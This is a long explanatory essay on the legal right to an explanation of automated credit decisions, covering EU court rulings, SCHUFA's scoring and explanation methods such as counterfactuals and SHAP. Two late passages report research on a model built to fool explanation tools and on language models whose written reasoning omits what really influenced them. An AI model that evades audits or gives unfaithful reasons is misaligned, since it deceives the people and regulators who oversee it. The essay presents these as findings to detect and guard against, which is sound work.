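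Suppose the agency gives 12 points to everyone aged 30 to 39, and Marta is 34. With the formula, her values and the intervals, she could add up her points and check that they come to 38. But the agency could have invented a formula that produces 38 for her. If she could apply the formula to other people's data and compare the results with their scores, she would probably notice that it was invented.

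The Vienna court believed that CK needed everything on the list to check whether the agency was telling the truth. It had reason to be suspicious, because the agency had sent her a favourable score. In February 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice how much a company must disclose. The Court of Justice paused the case until it had decided *SCHUFA*. That judgment did not settle the Vienna court's questions, and the Court of Justice ruled on CK's case on 27 February 2025.

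### How the Court of Justice found a right to an explanation

The Court began by comparing the GDPR's language versions, which are all equally valid. The information must be useful in the Dutch version, relevant in the Romanian and significant in the Spanish. The English "meaningful" can refer both to how easy the information is to understand and to how valuable it is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. The Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". From this the Court concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which software uses personal data to reach a specific result.

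It then looked at the surrounding articles. Article 12 requires concise and intelligible language throughout an access reply, including in the explanation of a decision's logic.

The Court relied mainly on the purpose of disclosing the logic involved in a decision, which is chiefly to let people contest that decision under Article 22(3). It cited Recital 71 and held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced.

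Selbst and Powles, and Malgieri and Comandé, were right about the outcome. The Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15, so it did not need Article 22(3) to mention one. It used the recital only to interpret Article 15. But the Court did not discuss the drafting history, so it left the strongest opposing argument unanswered.

#### Neither a formula nor every step

The agency cannot simply send CK a complex formula, because most people would not learn from a page of coefficients why a phone company turned them down. It also cannot describe every step in detail, because the description would be too long to count as concise. Nissenbaum identified the same problem with privacy notices, but a company explaining one decision can leave out everything that did not affect the result for that person.

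The company also cannot claim that its software is too complicated to explain. It must describe what it actually did so that the person can understand which of her data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that she should also understand how the company used them. Press releases are not binding, but a description of the procedure "actually applied" could hardly leave out how the data were used.

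The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. For Marta, the sentence "Without the unpaid €60 bill, your score would have been 52 instead of 38" would provide much of the required explanation. This method is optional, so a company may explain a decision in another way if people can understand it.

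#### The favourable score

The agency had to give CK access to the profile it had prepared for the operator and explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had shown her. Its statement about "equal weighting" did not explain the difference.

CK could notice this contradiction because the good score did not fit the refusal. If the agency had sent her a bad score and a false reason for it, nothing in the reply would have made her suspicious.

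### Trade secrets and other people's data

Companies have long refused to explain scores, arguing that their method is a trade secret. Under a 2016 EU directive, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a scoring formula may well qualify, but the fact that unpaid bills lower a credit score does not, because everybody in the trade knows it.

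Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a business or trade secret of the company or a third party. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. The competing interests have to be weighed in each case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

If the company believes that part of an explanation contains a trade secret or another person's data, it must give that part to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court took this procedure from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a 2023 judgment in which it let a national court look at third parties' data before deciding how much the opposing side should see.

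If Marta's agency objected to revealing its weights, the case could go as follows. The agency tells her which data it used and what counted most against her, since it may not withhold everything. It gives the exact weights to the authority, whose staff have a duty of confidentiality. The authority checks whether the weights are really secret and whether Marta needs them to contest her score. It then decides whether the agency must disclose all, some or none of the disputed material.

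The judgment leaves open whether a company must send the material to the authority as soon as it claims secrecy, or only after the person complains. The second reading is more workable, because an authority could not examine every access request in which a company claims confidentiality. But it relies on the person to complain, and they may not know that the company's objection is worth challenging.

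The procedure can also mean that only an authority or judge sees the protected data. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien, the Viennese court in CK's case, called this arrangement a "black box" and asked what the person must still receive. The Court of Justice set no minimum, except that the person cannot be refused everything. If the authority keeps the weights confidential, Marta has to trust that it checked them properly.

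### What courts and authorities have since ordered

In a circular dated twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) told credit agencies, through their trade association, to expect a high standard for their answers. A general description of scoring would probably not be enough, and the answer had to address the individual's own case. The authority reminded agencies that it could fine them for inadequate answers or failing to cooperate, and offered to discuss a code of conduct for credit scoring.

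#### The Austrian order of May 2025

On 28 May 2025, the Austrian Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint from December 2018. The case had moved to the court because the authority missed its six-month deadline for deciding the complaint. The court had then paused the case to wait for the answer in CK's case (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2024).

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that the agency answered the original access request with three pages, denied making any automated decisions and maintained that it had no specific scores for the complainant. During the proceedings it emerged that, in 2016 and 2018, the agency had sent companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light score" of 2, both of which meant very good creditworthiness.

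The agency also claimed that its method was a trade secret, but it did not identify the secret parts or submit them to the court, despite repeated requests. Six and a half years after the complaint, the court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain the logic of its scoring. The agency also had to state its purposes more precisely than "providing credit information" and "providing marketing information".

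#### A score that should not have existed

In September 2025 the Austrian authority found that a credit agency had broken the ban on automated decisions by calculating a "RiskIndicator" for a man and passing it on, according to the decision that noyb (2025) published. It also found that the agency had not told him about the automated decision beforehand and had answered his access request inadequately. The authority ordered the agency to provide an explanation within four weeks.

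datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* identifies the agency as KSV1870 and adds that the authority prohibited it from calculating and transmitting such scores about the complainant for automated decisions unless he consents. For him the prohibition may be worth more than the explanation, because it affects his future applications.

#### The score without each item of data

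A first-instance court in Bavaria issued the most specific order. A woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 and received only refusals, most without reasons. She sued the credit agency that had supplied the banks with her scores. In April 2025 the court ordered the agency to explain each listed score, and LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) sets out how the agency had to do so.

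For every score, the agency must state the result, the stored data it used, and what the score would have been without each item of data. Suppose a woman's score of 60 would have been 75 without a record of an unpaid bill, and 61 without a recent change of address. She could then see that the bill lowered her score much more than the move did.

If someone has two unpaid bills and either one is enough to lower the score, leaving out only one doesn't change the score, so each bill would wrongly seem to have no effect. In such cases, the court requires the agency to group similar items and give the score without the whole group.

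The judges preferred this to a formula because it helps people avoid behaviour that harms their score. Most people could do nothing with a formula, but it would help competitors. The judges also thought that nobody could rebuild the agency's software from such answers, which seems right for one person's file. Someone who collected thousands of answers might be able to estimate the weights, but the court added that the agency's market position probably depends less on its software than on the many companies that report data to it. The agency had announced that it intended to give comparable information in future.

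This is a change in German practice. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the weighting of the data as a trade secret, and the agency had relied on that ruling to withhold the weighting from people who asked for it.

### First there must be a decision

The right to an explanation applies to decisions, so a person may have to show that one was made. In a case that reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score on 14 April 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and their software can refuse these options automatically. The man sent his first access request to the credit agency two years after the lookup.

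The authority and the lower court sided with him. The lower court reasoned that the score could be decisive for companies that bought it, and did not examine what the mail-order company had done. The agency appealed and asked, with some sarcasm, whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision about him.

The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) agreed with the agency in June 2026. It held that the right under Article 15(1)(h) requires a concrete decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and that a mere possibility is not enough. Because the lower court had made no findings about such a decision, the judges set its ruling aside.

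The result fits the wording of Article 22, which concerns decisions that affect someone, but it places a burden on people who know little about what happened. A shop may respond to a low score by showing only "pay in advance" at the checkout. The customer sees no refusal and may assume that the shop offers nothing else. She can still learn through an ordinary access request that the shop bought her score, and then ask the shop how it used the score. If the shop has deleted its records by then, she can't trace the decision any further.

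This stricter test also makes the order of May 2025 look less secure. The scores in that case were very good, so companies receiving them would have little reason to turn the person away. A court that now requires a concrete harmful decision might refuse an explanation on the same facts.

The Bavarian judges also required a concrete decision but made it easier to prove. They went through the agency's list of enquiries with the woman and asked which ones had ended in a refusal. She had to show credibly that each refusal had happened. They then presumed that the score had been decisive, because banks pay for scores and rarely reconsider a small consumer loan after receiving a bad score. The agency could have rebutted this with evidence of how its customers decide, but it offered none. It pointed out that its contracts prohibit customers from processing the scores automatically, but this did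 not show what the banks did.

The Bavarian approach seems better suited to the facts, because a refused applicant knows that she was turned down, while the agency can ask its customers why. The Austrian court did not rule out such a presumption, since it only criticised the lower court for making no findings.

### Decisions that involve a human

Metikoš reads the words "at least" in Article 15(1)(h) as allowing for a duty to explain decisions in which a human took part. The Court of Justice did not settle this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the Vienna court had asked only about automated decisions and the Court limited its answer to them. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, also left the question open, writing in its circular that the right applies "in any event" to automated decisions.

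Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof, however, applies the right only to automated decisions, as the Amsterdam appeal court did in the Uber and Ola cases. The wording supports this narrow reading, because the provision begins by naming automated decisions under Article 22, which suggests that lawmakers had these in mind. Until the Court of Justice rules otherwise, people in Austria and the Netherlands will probably lose claims for an explanation of decisions that were not automated.

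The narrow reading has an odd result. An employee who has really studied Marta's application could probably explain the refusal in two sentences, but Article 15(1)(h) would not require the operator to give Marta that explanation. If software had refused her, the operator would have to explain the result even if that took considerable effort.

Marta might still find the disputed bill through an ordinary access request and guess that it counted against her, but nobody would have to tell her whether she was right.

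### Checking that an explanation is true

The Vienna court worried that a right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give false ones. The Court of Justice addressed only part of this concern. Under its judgment, people can use the ordinary right of access to check whether the data are correct, and a company must explain a result that contradicts what it told them earlier. But the court did not give people a way to verify the explanation itself, such as the full list that the Viennese expert proposed.

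If the agency tells Marta that the unpaid bill lowered her score by 14 points, she can test that explanation by having the bill corrected and requesting her score again. A rise from 38 to 52 would support the explanation. If the score stayed at 38, she would have good grounds for a complaint, although the agency might have changed its method or received new data in the meantime. The test doesn't work for things she cannot change, such as her age.

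Several people could compare their explanations and scores. If the agency tells fifty people that a recent move barely matters, but those who recently moved all score lower than similar people who didn't, there is reason to doubt the explanation. The group would need enough members with similar files, and they would have to share sensitive data with each other.

An authority is in a much better position because it can demand the software's records, enter Marta's data again and compare the result with the explanation. It can also check other people's scores without revealing them to her. The Austrian case decided in May 2025 shows why such powers matter. The agency had denied having specific scores, and the complainant learned otherwise only because a court was investigating.

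A company also may not be able to end a case by sending a better explanation late. In one Austrian appeal, the agency sent one and argued that the dispute was over, but the authority replied that the new answer still fell short. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) held that it could not treat the appeal as pointless on the agency's word, because the dispute was about whether the answer was good enough.

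None of this happens unless somebody examines the individual case. An authority can read the explanation to check whether a person could understand it, but has to compare it with what the software did to find out whether it is true.

### When an explanation helps

Edwards and Veale's objection still holds after the Court's judgment. The GDPR lets Marta contest an automated refusal, but it does not require the operator to give her a phone contract.

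An explanation is most useful when it reveals a mistake or something unlawful. For example, if the explanation shows that the agency lowered Marta's score because she is a woman, she has evidence for a discrimination claim. She can then enforce her right not to be discriminated against, which she might never have known to use without the explanation.

An explanation is less useful when the data are correct and the method is lawful. The woman in Bavaria objected to the use of her previous addresses, but the court accepted it because no one disputed the agency's statement that people who move often are harder to reach and more likely to miss payments. Knowing this, she can avoid moving again soon, but that is little help to someone whose lease is ending. Knowing that a missed payment hurt her score gives her something more practical to act on.

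The same court treated the lack of an explanation as a harm in its own right. The woman said that she felt like an outcast. The judges awarded her €3,000 because she was powerless against automated processing and could not tell which of her data counted for or against her, even though they thought the banks would probably have refused her anyway. But they denied much of what she had asked for, including a ban on the use of certain data, and she had to pay three quarters of the costs of the lawsuit.

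The right to contest is also harder to use when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. If the agency reviews Marta's score and raises it to 52, the operator has still refused her and might not reopen her application. If she complains to the operator, its staff may have only the score they received. She would do best to contest the score with the agency first and then ask the operator to decide again, but the GDPR doesn't set out a procedure for this.

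The Bavarian court found that the agency had no procedure for having an employee review a score. People could only dispute individual entries in their files. Someone whose entries were all correct could act on an explanation from such an agency only by filing a complaint or a lawsuit.

Even the Austrian ban on scoring the man without his consent has limits. A company that expects a score may reject him if it doesn't receive one, and he may feel he has to consent to get a contract.

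## How an explanation is computed and how it can mislead

The Court of Justice lets a company explain an automated refusal by telling the person how different data would have changed the result. For a complicated model, the company has to run a second program that feeds the model altered applications and records how the output changes. Several methods work this way, and they can produce different explanations for the same person even when all of them work correctly.

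### A refusal that anyone can recalculate

An invented lender scores loan applicants with this formula:

points = 300 + 10 × years at current address − 30 × accounts opened this year + 8 × monthly income in hundreds of euros

Applicants need 450 points. Lena has lived at her address for 2 years, has opened 3 accounts this year and earns €2,400 a month. That gives her 300 + 20 − 90 + 192 = 422 points, so the software turns her down.

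*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) calls models like this one interpretable because someone with enough training can follow how they turn inputs into a result. Large neural networks are "black boxes" that people can't follow in this way, so explaining them usually takes an outside method. Lena's formula is good for trying out those methods because everyone can see how it really works.

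### The nearest application that would have passed

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different decision. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, distinguish it from a semi-factual explanation, which names a change that would not have changed the decision. Lena would have passed with an income of €2,750, but with €2,700, the average among applicants, she would still have failed by four points.

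In 2017, the same year in which they denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a way to compute counterfactuals. They developed it with the computer scientist Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their method takes the real application, x, and searches for an altered application, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

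λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered application, and y′ is the output the person wants, in Lena's case 450 points. The first part of the sum is large if the altered application misses this target, and the second part, d, is large if it differs a lot from the real application. The number λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with changing the application.

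To calculate d, the method has to add up years, accounts and euros. It therefore divides each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants, and then adds the results. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. Suppose the spreads are 3 years, 1 account and €500. Lena could then have passed with any of these changes:

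| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 more years at her address | 452 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.0 |
| 1 account fewer | 452 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0 |
| €350 more income a month | 450 | 350 ÷ 500 = 0.7 |

The income change is the nearest. Combining it with one of the others doesn't help, because a change of one spread in income adds 40 points, while the same change in years or accounts adds only 30.

The search also needs a suitable λ. With λ at 0.001, the sum is smallest when Lena's income rises by €194, which gives her 437.5 points, so she would be refused again. With λ at 0.01, the increase is €334 and her score is 448.75. The program therefore raises λ until the result is close enough to the target, and someone still has to round the answer up to €350.

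The result depends on the spreads. If applicants' incomes had a spread of €300 instead of €500, the distance for income would be about 1.2, and the nearest change would be an account or an address. Lena would get different advice because other people's incomes differed less, although nothing about her or the formula had changed.

The nearest change may also be hard to make. If Lena has to move to another city for a job that pays €350 more, her years at the address drop to zero and she scores 430. She also can't undo opening an account. But if she opens no accounts next year and stays where she is, she will have 522 points on her present salary. The basic method wouldn't suggest this, because it looks for small changes to the form, and waiting a year makes large changes to two inputs.

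Górski describes "actionable recourse" methods, which suggest steps a person can take, such as cancelling a credit card, rather than impossible ones, such as becoming younger. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend offering several counterfactuals because the most useful one varies from person to person. A counterfactual describes the model at the time of the decision, so if the lender raises its pass mark to 470 before Lena finds a better job, she may fail again.

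### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution starts by comparing Lena's score with that of the average applicant, who has lived at the same address for 8 years, has opened 1 account this year and earns €2,700. The average applicant scores 566 points. Lena scores 144 fewer, and attribution divides that gap among the three inputs.

| Input | Lena | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
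| Years at address | 2 | 8 | 10 × (2 − 8) = −60 |
| Accounts opened this year | 3 | 1 | −30 × (3 − 1) = −60 |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,700 | 8 × (24 − 27) = −24 |

The usual way to divide such a gap is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share a group's gains among its members. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee turned it into SHAP, a widely used tool for machine learning. The calculation starts with the average applicant and swaps in Lena's real values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs, then averages the changes for each input.

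The order makes no difference for Lena's formula, because each input adds or subtracts the same number of points whatever the others are. It matters when inputs interact. Suppose one unpaid bill lowers a score by 15 points and a second lowers it no further. The Bavarian court wanted items of this kind grouped. In the Shapley calculation, whichever bill comes first takes off 15 points and the other takes off nothing, so each averages −7.5. The total is right, but a woman who has one bill deleted will gain nothing, rather than 7.5 points, until the other is deleted too.

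With ten inputs there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use a shortcut. LIME, another popular method, does not use orders. It runs the model on many small variations of one application and fits a simple formula to the results. This formula approximates the model for similar applications.

An attribution also depends on whom the company compares the applicant with. If the lender compares Lena with young applicants who average 2 years at their address, 2 accounts and €2,400, the attributions are 0, −30 and 0, so the attribution for her address changes from −60 to 0.

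### Two correct answers

Attribution ranks Lena's income last, but the nearest counterfactual raises it. Both explanations are correct. Attribution compares her with an average applicant, who scores far above the pass mark, and her income is close to average. The counterfactual is the smallest change, measured in spreads, that would gain her 28 points, and a moderate increase in income is enough.

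The lender can choose which explanation to send, and Lena can't see that choice. To avoid discussing its penalty for new accounts, it can send her only the sentence about income without saying anything false. If it sends only the attributions, she may conclude that a raise would hardly help. A lender with a formula this short could avoid the problem by sending her the formula with both explanations.

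### SCHUFA's points table

In 2026, SCHUFA, the credit agency that had kept its weights secret from OQ, began Germany's largest test of this idea. Its new score runs from 100 to 999 and is made up of points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and says that people and companies now see the same number. The table shows the points for seven of the criteria.

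| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 with none; 100 once settled, 135 a year later, 152 after two years |
| Inquiries and contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | 117 for none, 82 for one, 44 for two, 0 for three or more |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past 12 months | 99 for none or one, falling to 0 from four |
| Time at current address | 0 at first, 6 from seven months, 63 in the tenth year, 94 from 20 years |
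| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 under three months, rising to 69 from 20 years |
| Property loan or guarantee for one | 55 with, 0 without |
| Credit status | 19 for an instalment loan paid off properly, 0 for one that is open or ended badly |

SCHUFA lists the remaining five as the age of the oldest credit card, the age of the newest framework loan, recent instalment loans, the longest remaining loan term and whether an identity check exists. If a perfect file scores 999, these five are together worth up to 282 points.

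Some of SCHUFA's statements can now be checked with simple arithmetic. SCHUFA puts the weight of inquiries at around 20 percent, down from 40 percent in its old score for banks. According to SCHUFA, the two inquiry criteria are worth up to 117 and 99 points, together 216 of 999, or 21.6 percent. The points also match the bottom of the scale, since someone with a freshly settled default and no points for anything else has exactly 100. If a default is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score and just reports the default to the company that asks.

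The table also shows consequences that a vague description would hide. Under SCHUFA's rules, a woman who moves house after twenty years loses 94 points. If she also opens a new current account, she loses another 35, unless another inquiry or contract in the same 28 days already counts. The total of 129 points is more than the 112 lost for a default settled two years ago. If she also closes her old account and it was her oldest bank contract, she can lose up to 69 more.

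#### Who uses it, and what else they can buy

A refused applicant can learn from the table only if the company used this score. SCHUFA reported that about 25 percent of the companies using its older industry scores had switched, and expected about half to do so by the end of 2026. The transition lasts until the end of 2028. For the older scores, SCHUFA describes types of data, such as previous payment defaults and the use of credit, instead of publishing a points table.

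In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside lower-court rulings on an old SCHUFA score and sent four cases back to Dresden, as *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (ntv, 2026) reports. According to *Schufa muss transparenter werden* (taz, 2026), people should receive information about the score if it puts a contract at risk. Since 20 November, SCHUFA has also had to disclose what influences its score most, according to *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026).

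Banks that have switched to SCHUFA's new score may also look at other scores and data. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a comment on research by the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR, describes a separate mortgage score with other criteria and weights. Business customers can also buy summary data from a pool of up to 40 items, such as the number of a person's current loans. The magazine had praised the new score and accepts special models, since a bank has to judge a €500,000 mortgage differently from a €5,000 loan, but it criticizes the fact that consumers see only one of the tools. SCHUFA rejects the criticism, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

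#### Points that people can add up but not accept

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation vzbv, analyses complaints about the new score that its member consumer advice centres collected between March and May 2026. The complaints are detailed reports of striking cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Several people saw their rating fall when the system changed, although their finances had stayed the same. The points table can't explain such a fall because it accounts only for the new number. The old number came from a formula SCHUFA has not published, and the two scales are not directly comparable. People who asked for an explanation got general information about the method or, in one case, no reply. When a man asked SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, it asked him for an official certificate that he would have had to pay for.

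Another man had more than €300,000 available, no debts and a score of 695. None of the twelve criteria measures income or savings, so his money could not raise his score. A mortgage could have earned him 55 points because, according to SCHUFA's statistics, people with property loans default less often. He could work all this out from the table and still think the result was wrong. Someone in Hesse similarly asked what their home had to do with their finances.

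### When the explanation doesn't match the model

For a model without a points table, people depend on explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods on data that included German credit files and American records on reoffending. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most and in what order, and sometimes about whether an input had raised or lowered the result. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to settle these conflicts and tended to use rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

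Some of this disagreement is harmless. Lena's two explanations differ, but both are right, and her lender can state which question each one answers. The problem arises when two attribution methods are both supposed to measure how much an input mattered, but one ranks income as the main reason and the other ranks it near the bottom. The company then has to choose between them, and it could choose the one that looks best.

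#### A model built to deceive

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how a dishonest company could go further. Both methods test a model by sending it altered applications, many of which describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old whose bank account is 25 years old. Slack's team trained a detector to recognise such applications. They then sent real applications to a model that decided by race or gender and artificial ones to a harmless model, so the explanation program mostly received the harmless model's decisions.

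The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP. It requires deliberate fraud, and the experiment gives no evidence that any lender does it. But a supervisory authority could miss a discriminatory model if it accepts the output of a company's own explanation program. It would probably catch the model if it sent real files through the live system and changed only the applicant's sex.

#### Equally good models, opposite decisions

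An explanation can also describe a model accurately without showing how arbitrary the decision was. Suppose the lender had tested a second formula that takes off 20 points per new account instead of 30, and both formulas predicted repayment equally well in past data. Lena would have 452 points under the second formula and get the loan. Her explanation would leave this out because it covers only the formula the lender picked.

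Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured how often models of similar accuracy disagree about the same person in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). In a well-known set of records on American defendants, a model 1 percent less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17 percent of people. For 44 percent, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equal models was used. The share will differ in credit data, but people close to a pass mark are the most likely to be affected in any setting.

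### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can write a fluent explanation without any extra program. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the reasons models write are the real ones. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

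Both models date from early 2025 and were tested on quiz questions rather than loan files, so the percentages don't carry over to a lender today, but the weakness does. If an insurer's model refuses a claim partly because of the claimant's surname, the letter it writes may mention only a missing receipt. The employee who signs the letter can't detect the omission by reading it.

The insurer could test whether the surname affected the decision by using the same method as Chen's team. It would change only the surname and resubmit the claim many times, because a language model may answer the same claim differently each time. If the model refuses the claim less often with the new surname, the surname mattered, whatever reason the letter gives.

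### What people do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people can use it. In the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its estimate. Those who saw a two-input model with its weights were best at predicting what the model would estimate. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, probably because they had too many numbers to deal with.

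Van der Waa and colleagues found a similar split in *Evaluating XAI* (2021), where people judged a system's advice on insulin doses. Rule-based explanations slightly improved their understanding of the system. Both rules and examples made them more likely to follow its advice, even when it was wrong. An explanation could likewise lead a refused applicant to accept a mistaken decision.

The participants in these two experiments used a model but had not been turned down by it. Yurrita and colleagues came closer to Lena's situation in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), in which 267 people judged invented loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. These findings are about perceptions, and none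 of the three studies tested whether explanations help people get wrong decisions reversed.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, doubt that the usual explanations can help much. They distinguish two things that refused applicants may want. If Lena wants "recourse", she accepts that the lender judged her correctly and wants to know how to become a better risk. If she wants "contestability", she believes she would have repaid the loan and wants evidence that the decision was wrong. Counterfactuals suit recourse better than contestability.

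Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an implausible explanation does not prove the model wrong about the applicant who received it. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise her chances, which she might present as proof of a faulty model. If she is right that this is absurd, the model makes an error for somebody whose data are close to hers, but its estimate for her own application could still be correct. They reach similar conclusions about counterfactuals and about Anchors, a method for finding a rule sufficient to determine the outcome.

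They propose three kinds of evidence that should count instead, judged by the lender's own aim of refusing only people who won't repay:

- Incorrect data. If one of Lena's three accounts belongs to a stranger with a similar name, she really has 452 points.
- Conflicting predictions from models with equally good support, as with the lender's second formula.
- Facts that the model ignores and that would change the assessment. The man with €300,000 and a score of 695 could show his bank statement.

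An ordinary access request can reveal incorrect data, and the applicant usually knows which facts were ignored. But only the lender can easily find out whether its other models would have accepted her. If applicants were allowed to choose the most favourable of many good models, almost everyone just below the pass mark would find one that accepted them, so the pass mark would stop working. The lender could avoid this by averaging several models, or by referring applications to an employee when the models disagree.

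### Justifying the decision instead

The person from Hesse who complained about the home and the finances wants to know why it is right to count an address at all. The points table already supplies the calculation, but not this justification. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) makes the general point that someone who asks why a bank rejected a credit card application wants reasons that justify the rejection, not only its causes.

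Górski builds a legal argument on this difference. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at an idea from how they defend it. For example, a chemist may think of a structure in a dream, but colleagues judge it by the evidence. In Górski's view, technical explanations describe how the software arrived at a result, and customers often get either too little information, such as a notice that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no link to their situation. The company then formally meets its duty to explain without giving customers knowledge they can use. A justification would instead defend the refusal by legal, procedural and social standards.

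For Lena it might read: "Of past applicants with 420 to 450 points, one in six did not repay. We count recent accounts because people who open several at once fall behind more often, even at the same income. We do not use your age or sex." She could dispute each sentence, for example by asking for the figures or pointing out that she opened the accounts to switch banks. Prajescu and Confalonieri want software to support this kind of exchange by setting out arguments, exceptions and counterarguments, as lawyers do. They list testing it in real judicial settings as an open task.

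The main reply is that a company can justify a decision well with reasons that had nothing to do with it. If the lender's model marked Lena down for being a woman, the lender could still defend the refusal by pointing to her three new accounts. Every figure could be accurate, and a judge might find the refusal reasonable. To discover the discrimination, someone has to examine what the model did, and the justification was meant to replace that kind of explanation. Górski argues for reading the law to cover both the technical explanation and the justification, which is less radical in this respect than the paper's title.

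Another objection, which Zerilli and colleagues raised in 2019, is that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. A bank clerk may not know why an applicant made a bad impression, and can invent good reasons afterwards. Müller answers that nobody expects full transparency from people or machines. People ask for a justification "to an extent", and for more when more is at stake. That seems reasonable for credit, where one formula is used to assess millions of people and its owner can test it in ways that nobody can test a clerk.

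SCHUFA partly justifies its address points by explaining that people who have moved recently are more likely to get into payment difficulties, and that the risk falls the longer they stay. However, its description of the criterion gives no default rates, so a woman who has just moved for a better job can calculate that she lost 94 points but not whether the extra risk justifies losing 94, 30 or none.

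## Explanation rights in credit, platform-work and AI law, and outside the EU

If an employee had read Lena's file and refused her the loan, the GDPR would probably give her no right to the reasons, at least in Austria and the Netherlands. Two newer EU directives provide that right for consumer loans and for work through apps such as Uber. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may provide it for some other decisions. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

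In the 2018 study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius advised against a general law on AI, because the problems differ by sector, and suggested considering rules for each sector. The EU now has both a general AI law and laws for particular sectors.

| EU law | What triggers the duty | Does a real human decision remove it? | What the organisation must explain | When | Who enforces it |
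|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Yes, on the Austrian and Dutch reading | The procedure and principles it applied to the person's data | On request, normally within a month | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | No | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | On request | National consumer credit authorities and courts |
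| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision about a platform worker that software takes or supports | No | The decision, with written reasons for serious ones such as a suspension | Without undue delay; written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | Data protection and labour authorities, and courts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, if the person considers it harmful | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no fixed deadline | Market surveillance authorities |

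### Consumer credit

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Article 18(8) lets the consumer demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed her creditworthiness, give her own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. Górski treats this as the central provision for explaining credit scores.

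The assessment only has to "involve" automated processing. If an employee considers a computer-generated score along with Lena's payslips and then refuses her, the lender still owes her an explanation, however carefully the employee read the file.

The lender must promptly tell a refused applicant that it turned her down and, if applicable, that it used automated processing. If the refusal is based on a credit database, the lender must also identify the categories of data it considered and the database itself, although a privacy notice need not identify the database.

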